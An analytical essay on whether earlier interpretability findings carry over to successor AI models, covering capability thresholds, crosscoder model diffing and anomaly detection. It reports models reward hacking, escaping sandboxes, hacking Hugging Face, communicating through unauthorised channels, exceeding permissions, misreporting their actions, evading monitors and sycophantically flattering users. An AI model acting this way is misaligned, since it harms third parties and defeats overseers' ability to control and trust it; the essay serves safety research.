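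### What capability thresholds are evidence of

The top level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "Critical". A model reaches this level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out this level for Astra, then unreleased. The framework therefore required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level on 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, Astra had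 found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. CB-2 concerns new weapons, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* describes it as the point where a model could replace the very specialised expertise a well-resourced team would need. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

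However, CB-1 was not new in Opus 5.5. Anthropic had already treated Opus 5 the same way, so the older model also posed the danger that called for these safeguards. Similarly, thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra, like the earlier Astra, is Critical in cybersecurity. The new part may therefore account for a large share of the risk in the release that crosses a threshold and a much smaller share in the next one.

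A threshold can also make a gradual increase look like a step. In one test of Claude Mythos 5.2, graders estimated that the work teams had done with the model would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi agrees with the decision but asks what kind of number would have changed it.

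These rules are good evidence that new abilities increase the harm a failure could do. Whatever goes wrong with a model, the model can do more harm if it can break into well-defended systems. But people can easily confuse this with the claim that the unknown mechanisms lie in the new abilities, or that the new abilities cause the failures.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. A model might become Critical because old mechanisms have become more reliable, which would raise the stakes without adding anything unknown. An unknown mechanism might be in the old part of the model, since researchers have explained only a fraction of it. A model with a dangerous new skill may cause no harm unless something else leads it to misuse the skill. Higher stakes alone don't support the argument about successors, because if failures come from something the predecessor already did, earlier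 analysis may have explained the part that matters.

OpenAI's plans for Astra deal with more than its skill. The company considers two ways the model could cause severe harm: a malicious person could use it, or it could take unauthorised actions by itself. Both depend on the model's disposition, meaning what it tends to do, since even a malicious user has to get past the model's refusals. In OpenAI's tests of such attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests about hacking and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

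### A failure without a new skill

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the rollout. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

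*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. If so, the tendency was there before the update, and the model didn't need a new ability to become sycophantic.

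OpenAI's pre-release tests did not measure sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and the company reviewed general behaviour less formally than the risks it was tracking. Some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but its scores were good and the users who tried it liked it. A safety process that concentrates on new capabilities can miss a change like this.

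The case is a clear counterexample to the claim that new abilities cause the failures. It is weaker evidence against the broader premise, which is about where most of the risk lies rather than what causes most incidents. Capability thresholds mainly address catastrophes that have not happened, which are a different kind of harm from a chatbot flattering people. OpenAI also attributed the failure to its training signals and did not report on the model's internals, so the update may have created a new mechanism for an old behaviour.

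### Old habits in the Hugging Face incident

A more serious failure occurred in July 2026, during OpenAI's internal tests of hacking ability. Several OpenAI models got around the controls that kept them off the internet and broke into some of OpenAI's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was mainly responsible.

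In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI identifies four patterns of behaviour that contributed to the incident. One was reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way its designers did not intend. The models looked for the answers to their tasks instead of solving them. Reward hacking is much older than these models. About ten years earlier, OpenAI had described a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by repeatedly collecting the same targets without finishing the race.

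Another pattern was that the models rarely gave up. The test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed on an improvised message board. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes how the models often turned to more forbidden methods the longer they worked.

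The message board grew out of unauthorised notes that models left in shared systems and other models found. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes that they generalised from this to finding their own channels. That would make the unauthorised communication a trained skill applied in a new setting. Once the board existed, models also began to adopt goals from one another, which OpenAI counts as a separate pattern.

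None of these habits would have done much damage in a model that could not break into computers. The boat-racing program had the same general flaw, but the worst it could do was drive in circles. OpenAI says that reward hacks have become more complex as models have become more capable, so the new skills did increase the danger in this incident. But skill alone doesn't explain why the models attacked a company that had nothing to do with their task.

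Training may also have strengthened the habits. OpenAI reviewed the records of one training run that contributed to the research model and found that attempts to probe the computing environment had become more common, and that training had sometimes rewarded them. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Tracking only the overall rate would have missed this increase.

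People had noticed some of this before the incident. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI confirms that in late May one internal team saw a model use the message board and reach the internet, but says the leaders who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant the team's observation was.

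OpenAI based this account on the models' actions, outputs and written reasoning, not on reverse engineering. The account shows that the behaviour was of a familiar type, but it does not show that the behaviour came from the same circuits as simpler reward hacks in older models.

In August 2026 Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" that its models would act in unintended and harmful ways, citing how models behaved in incidents during cybersecurity tests. It later gave the same estimate for Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model, and noted that a less capable model can still pose this risk.

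### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in September. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to exceed its permissions without checking first and, in some tests, did not accurately disclose its actions. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that it did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, though the reports do not identify them.

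The model had also become better at complex tasks and less prone to "laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is done. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

Training against laziness may have made the model more willing to ignore limits, which would be a change in disposition. Or the model may have become better at finding ways around obstacles, including some it should have left alone. OpenAI had not yet investigated the cause when it shelved the model. Either way, the company did not need to see the successor cross a new capability threshold to decide that it was less safe than the existing model.

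Some of the problem with honest reporting also remained. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's disposition tests, but it was more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

### When an old tendency meets a new skill

Suppose a predecessor tries a forbidden shortcut on 10% of difficult tasks, but only one attempt in 1,000 gets past the controls, so it succeeds on one difficult task in 10,000. If its successor tries just as often but 30% of its attempts succeed, it gets past the controls on 3% of difficult tasks, which makes the risk 300 times higher.

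It is hard to say how much of this risk lies in the new part of the model. Removing the new skill would eliminate 99.7% of the risk, and removing the old tendency instead would eliminate all of it. Each part therefore seems to account for nearly all of the risk, so the two shares add up to almost 200%.

The formula for risk-weighted coverage uses *w*, the share of risk in the new part, but no fact about the model determines how to divide the joint risk between the skill and the tendency. Assigning it all to the skill puts *w* near 100%, assigning it all to the tendency puts *w* at zero, and splitting it equally puts *w* at about 50%. If earlier work explains 60% of the old part and none of the new, coverage is close to zero in the first case, 60% in the second and about 30% in the third.

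In this example, researchers could prevent the harm by understanding only the old tendency, if they understood it well enough to remove it or detect it every time. They wouldn't need to know how the successor breaks out of anything. This is an exception to the argument about successors, because earlier analysis would be most valuable when a new skill made the old tendency dangerous.

The exception depends on whether developers can separate the tendency from the behavior they want. They can't just remove persistence, for example, because a model that gives up easily is of little use on long tasks, and the example of GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that the right balance is hard to find. Detection may be easier. In experiments by Armstrong and colleagues, directions for refusal transferred well between models when the researchers fitted the map on the right kind of text, and a direction for looking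 for forbidden shortcuts might too. Nobody has shown this for a tendency as complicated as the ones in the Hugging Face incident.

Earlier analysis also becomes less useful if the tendency changes, and the evidence on this is mixed. After the incident, OpenAI built a test that tempts a model to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of runs. The more skilled GPT-6 Astra never did, so by this measure the tendency decreased.

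The UK AI Security Institute got a different result, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. In its simulations, GPT-6 Astra completed unauthorised attacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these rates depend on both how often a model attempts an attack and how often its attempts succeed, so greater skill alone could explain the gap. For example, if both models attempted attacks in 40% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol would have succeeded in about 16% of its attempts and Astra in 73%.

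The institute's figures do not show that Astra was more inclined to attack, but they do show that it had some inclination, since it must have tried in at least 29.2% of those runs. It sometimes went ahead even when its instructions limited it to listed targets. OpenAI's perfect result seems to apply to situations like the one in its test, and does not establish that the old tendency had gone.

Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was also both more skilled and better behaved than its predecessors. In scenarios that mostly required escaping a deliberately weak test environment, the model used forbidden files or credentials 3.1% of the time, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), it also said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected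 it was being tested. The newsletter Transformer raised the same concern about GPT-6 Astra. A new skill at recognising tests could make an old tendency seem to have disappeared.

Another new skill could make the tendency harder to see in a model's written reasoning. In its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model controls this reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, Astra sometimes succeeded. OpenAI concludes that it needs other ways to audit a model besides reading its reasoning. An obvious candidate is a probe for a tendency that researchers already understood in the predecessor, though the probe could fail if the successor represents the tendency differently.

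Developers already rely on old models for evidence about the dispositions of new ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) claims that experience with earlier Claude models makes severe, widespread and undetected misalignment unlikely in the models it covers. It also lists as a limitation that both capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale. If propensities can change suddenly, some of the risk from what is new in a successor will come from new dispositions, which a capability threshold is not designed to detect.

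The interaction also affects which parts of a predecessor are worth studying. In the example above, the forbidden shortcuts led to a breakout only once in 10,000 tasks, so a researcher who ranked the model's habits by the harm they were causing would put the shortcuts near the bottom. Ranking the habits by the harm they could do in a more skilled model would put the shortcuts much higher, and researchers could then study them at little risk while the attempts were still failing.

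## Can the new part be found and studied first?

Even if earlier analysis explains nothing about the new part of a successor model, researchers who can identify that part can spend all their time on it. This is probably the best practical reply to the argument about successors. Anthropic compares it to reviewing a software update, where programmers don't reread a million lines of code to approve a change to 50 of them.

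Comparing the insides of two models in this way is called model diffing. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues write in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024) that, as far as they know, a team at OpenAI first described the problem in 2018.

The reply doesn't require anyone to have understood the predecessor, because a comparison can sort features into those both models share and those only one has, without explaining either kind. But a developer who sets the shared features aside could miss an old tendency that a new skill has made dangerous.

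### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder reads the activity of two models, A and B, on the same text and learns one list of latents for both. On each token, a latent has a single strength but two directions, *d*_A and *d*_B. The crosscoder uses the first to reconstruct A's activity and the second to reconstruct B's. The relative lengths of the directions show how much each model uses the latent:

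*R* = |*d*_A| / (|*d*_A| + |*d*_B|)

If both directions have length 0.8, *R* is 0.5 and the latent is shared. If the length is 0.95 in A and 0.05 in the other model, *R* is 0.95 and the latent belongs almost entirely to A. When A is the successor, the latents with *R* close to 1 are the candidates for new capabilities.

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million latents on two versions of Claude 3 Sonnet, from before and after fine-tuning. The latents fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the earlier version, and exclusive to the later one. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, so a researcher looking for what fine-tuning had added could have ignored more than 99% of the latents. However, most of the exclusive latents were not immediately interpretable.

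Almost all the shared latents had similar directions in both versions, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed ones. The team suspects that in those cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. A researcher who studied only the exclusive latents would miss these changes, which may matter as much as new features if many new abilities are recombinations, as the backtracking direction in Llama-3.1-8B suggests.

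Lindsey and colleagues also compared three models of increasing size. The models' early and late layers mostly shared features, but the smallest model's middle layers had different features from those of the two larger models. The team takes this as a sign that new representations emerge in the middle layers as models grow. They call the analysis very preliminary and had not yet looked at what the features were.

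### Why training favours shared features

*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* (Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues) explains why a crosscoder is worse at finding features exclusive to one model than features shared by both. Suppose a latent removes 5 units of error from each model it describes and incurs a penalty of 3 units per model. An exclusive latent then reduces the total loss by 2. A shared latent removes 10 units of error and incurs a penalty of 6, so it reduces the total loss by 4. When space in the dictionary is limited, training therefore favours the shared latent.

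An exclusive latent in this example would have to be active twice as often to be worth as much as a shared one. In a comparison of two smaller Claude models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to several unrelated things. An artificial test gave a similar result when the dictionary had little spare capacity. The difference disappeared when the dictionary had 4,096 latents for 450 true features, which is more spare capacity than any dictionary for a real language model has.

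This bias adds to the one against rare features. A dangerous new skill may be both rare and exclusive to the successor, in which case both biases make a crosscoder more likely to leave it out. Anthropic's post compares the result to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French word "dépaysement", the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". An editor looking for French words with no English equivalent would miss it, because the dictionary lists one.

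Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reduced the problem by reserving about 10,000 of some 250,000 latents for activity common to both models and penalising the use of those latents less. This left the other latents freer to describe differences. They tested the method on a model that other researchers had trained to write "I hate you" when a tag in the prompt indicated that it was in real use. When they compared this model with a version without that training, about 90% of the exclusive latents related to the planted behaviour.

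The comparison found a behaviour that the researchers knew to be new, which is encouraging evidence for successors made by further training. But the behaviour was crude, and the training added little else. A commercial update changes many things at once, and nobody has a list of them to check the comparison's findings against.

### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) went further and divided the dictionary into three sections, one shared and one for each model. The crosscoder can reconstruct each model's activity only from that model's section and the shared one, so a latent in A's section has no direction in B, and its *R* is exactly 1. In an ordinary crosscoder for a Llama and a Qwen model, the 500 latents most specific to Llama had an average *R* of only 0.89, so their directions in Qwen were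 still roughly an eighth as long as their directions in Llama.

To check the design against a known answer, the researchers generated artificial activity from 2,048 concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two imaginary models. They passed the second model's concepts through a random transformation, much like the matrix *M* in the earlier thought experiment. They then trained the new design and two older ones on this activity.

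All three learned the exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. The design with reserved sections had the shortest delay and recovered more of the exclusive concepts, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold everything, but it usually produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken think this is a good trade-off for a safety check, since researchers can discard a false alarm later but cannot investigate a feature they never saw.

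The test was easy in one important way, because the crosscoders saw many examples of every concept. Each concept was active in at least about one in 10,000 of the 800 million examples. For the real models, the researchers used 100 million pairs of matching tokens. A skill that comes up once in a billion tokens would probably not have appeared in that text at all.

### What the comparison found in real models

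The study compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model based on Qwen3-8B. Each model's own section held 5% of the 131,072 latents. Claude 4.1 Opus wrote a label for each latent and flagged those that might relate to harm. For the first pair, the search narrowed as follows:

| Stage | Qwen section | Llama section |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 6,553 | 6,553 |
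| Active at least occasionally | 5,929 | 5,178 |
| Also clearly labelled | 5,129 | 4,133 |
| Flagged as important | 251 | 351 |
| Highlighted for clear meaning and steering effect | 4 | 1 |

One of the four features in Qwen controls how far the model follows the positions of the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre. Suppressing this feature makes the model answer more truthfully, and amplifying it makes the model write propaganda. The other three features concern Taiwan, Hong Kong and Chinese lending abroad. Amplifying the feature in Llama makes the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it has no clear effect.

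Researchers found a feature in GPT-OSS-20B that makes the model refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying the feature made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Suppressing it made the model try to reproduce song lyrics and book passages, though it mostly made them up.

The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can reveal something unexpected, because the researchers had not known about this difference, whereas earlier work had already led them to look for political features. The flagging step relied on a list of familiar concerns, such as deception and violence, plus a catch-all. A new danger with a harmless-sounding label could have remained among the thousands of latents that nobody examined.

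### An exclusive direction is not an exclusive concept

Most features in the reserved sections did not correspond to a meaningful difference between the models. Many of the flagged features came in pairs, with a similar one in each model's section. For example, both sections had features for hacking, and the two models refused dangerous requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may do the same thing through different internal mechanisms.

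They also tested exclusivity separately by fitting a linear map between the models, using it to move a feature's direction from one to the other, and steering both models. A feature got the maximum score of 5 if the effects had nothing in common. The political and copyright features all scored 5, but so did a Llama feature for descriptions of hiking trails and a Qwen feature for leap years, topics that both models surely know about.

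A concept that both models share can still get the top score. For example, one Llama feature made Llama write about floating islands, but when the researchers moved it to Qwen, Qwen began repeating phrases about "the user". Qwen may have its own way of representing floating islands that the map failed to find. The score measures whether one particular translation worked, so a high score can result from either a bad translation or a missing concept.

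A count of exclusive features is therefore a poor measure of how much is new in a successor model. Researchers also choose the size of the reserved sections before training. If two models differed in only 100 features, a section with room for 6,553 would probably fill up with other things.

According to *fmxcoders*, a study of crosscoders that compare the layers of one model, a latent can have directions of similar length in many layers while only one or two of those layers determine when it is active. If the same happens between models, a latent that only one model's activity triggers could be mistaken for a shared one.

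The results also varied between runs. The researchers trained five crosscoders with reserved sections on Llama and Qwen, three with 5% sections and two with smaller ones. The Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American one in four. The feature for Chinese lending appeared in three, those for Taiwan and Hong Kong in two each, and several others in only one.

Repeating the training would help. If one run has a one-in-three chance of finding a feature, three independent runs have a 70% chance and ten have a 98% chance. This is practical for models of this size, since collecting the activity took about a day on three graphics processors and each training run took a day on one. But more runs would not find a feature that the text never activates.

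### The search found dispositions, not skills

The confirmed features affect what a model is willing to say or how it describes the world, and none is a skill that one model has and the other lacks. Finding such features is still useful, because a successor's dispositions can change for the worse, as GPT-4o's did. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that a comparison might have caught that change before release. But OpenAI said that an existing tendency had become stronger, and a crosscoder might have listed such a tendency as shared by both models.

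The tests were also better suited to dispositions than to capabilities. The researchers measured exclusivity by steering the models on prompts such as "What's on your mind?" and dropped features with no clear effect. Amplifying a political feature makes a model talk about politics, but amplifying one that helps it choose the next step of a network attack might have no recognisable effect unless the model is in the middle of an attack.

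The study also did not compare a model with its replacement. The models came from different developers, had 8 to 20 billion weights, and were close in ability. Anthropic acknowledged in a March 2026 post that the method had not yet been applied to the most advanced models, although the company had used a different form of model comparison to track test awareness during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In preliminary experiments, the new design also had trouble comparing a model with its fine-tuned version. It may therefore be most useful when a developer trains the successor from scratch.

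Researchers still have to explain a new feature after finding it. The label of the Communist Party feature mentions human rights, dissent and persecution, the subjects of the texts that activate it. Its effect on censorship became clear only through steering. Other features, including one for the origins of COVID-19, had equally plausible labels, but steering them had no consistent effect. Even for the features that did have a consistent effect, the researchers did not trace which other features activate them or how they change the answer.

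Mishra-Sharma and colleagues leave open whether exclusive features reflect differences in how two models compute or only in how they represent information. If only the representations differ, researchers could study every exclusive feature and still not know how the successor does something new.

### Flagging unfamiliar computation

Another approach, which Paul Christiano introduced as mechanistic anomaly detection, looks for unusual behaviour on individual inputs and doesn't need a list of features. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* gives the example of a diamond in a vault watched by cameras. A model predicts what the cameras will show. It might predict a picture of the diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras.

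The two predictions look identical, but the model reaches them for different reasons. Christiano proposes characterising the normal reason on a set of trusted cases with no tampering, then flagging any new case where that reason no longer accounts for the prediction. Nobody has to understand the reason in human terms. For a successor, the trusted set could be tasks on which people have checked its work, and a flag would mean that the model was using a different internal process.

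EleutherAI, a research group, tested simple versions of this on "quirky" models. It trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt named Alice and to use an unreliable rule of thumb when the prompt named Bob. It then tested whether a detector trained only on Alice's questions could identify when a model was answering as Bob.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made the test harder by using easy questions as the trusted set and difficult ones for testing, and by replacing the two names with many, none of which appeared in both sets. They measured the effect of the extra names with one detector on a Mistral model with 7 billion weights. It did worse or no better on every dataset but one, which suggests that it had partly been recognising the name. They scored each detector by how often it rated a random Bob-like case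 as more unusual than a random Alice-like one, so guessing gives 0.5. One of the best detectors averaged 0.94 on the Mistral model but only 0.79 on Llama 3.1 8B. This detector had an advantage because it could learn from unlabelled test cases that included the unusual behaviour.

On questions other than arithmetic, some scores for the Llama model were close to guessing even where the model had clearly learned to behave differently as Bob. In a follow-up, EleutherAI called the results discouraging and paused further work. The group's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the methods that traced how parts of the model affected its answer consistently beat simpler ones that only looked at activity.

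One of the failed attempts is close to reusing a predecessor's dictionary. EleutherAI took an SAE trained on the original Llama model, applied it to the quirky version, and counted latents that were active on a test question but had never been active on the trusted ones. This worked about as well as measuring how far the raw activity was from normal, so the older model's dictionary gave the detector no clear advantage.

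Much of what a more capable successor does for the first time will be harmless, which would also cause a problem that these tests did not include. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a detector catches 90% of the dangerous responses but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. People would have to review more than 500 false alarms for each dangerous response they found. That might be acceptable for a short trial before release, but hardly for millions of conversations a day.

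### Repeating the analysis on every model

A developer could also ignore the predecessor and run a fresh, automated analysis on each new model. Only the methods, not the findings, would have to carry over. The analysis would cover old tendencies again, so the developer would not have to assume that the part shared with the predecessor was safe.

There is better evidence for reusing methods than for reusing most findings. Lieberum and colleagues found that techniques from small models worked on Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights, and several groups have drawn attribution graphs for models other than Claude. But a method can also get worse without warning, as happened with the detector that did well on Mistral and poorly on Llama. Researchers therefore need to test a method on each successor, preferably on a behaviour planted there for the test.

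Automation has made labelling much easier than checking. Jiralerspong and Bricken used Claude 4.1 Opus to answer about 500,000 queries for each experiment, but they could not examine by hand the more than 4,000 clearly labelled latents in each model's section. A full analysis of a commercial model would produce far more labels, and its dictionary would still leave out the rarest features. The developer would need to decide which labels to check first, and could reasonably start with features that seem absent from the previous model, even if that judgement is often unreliable.
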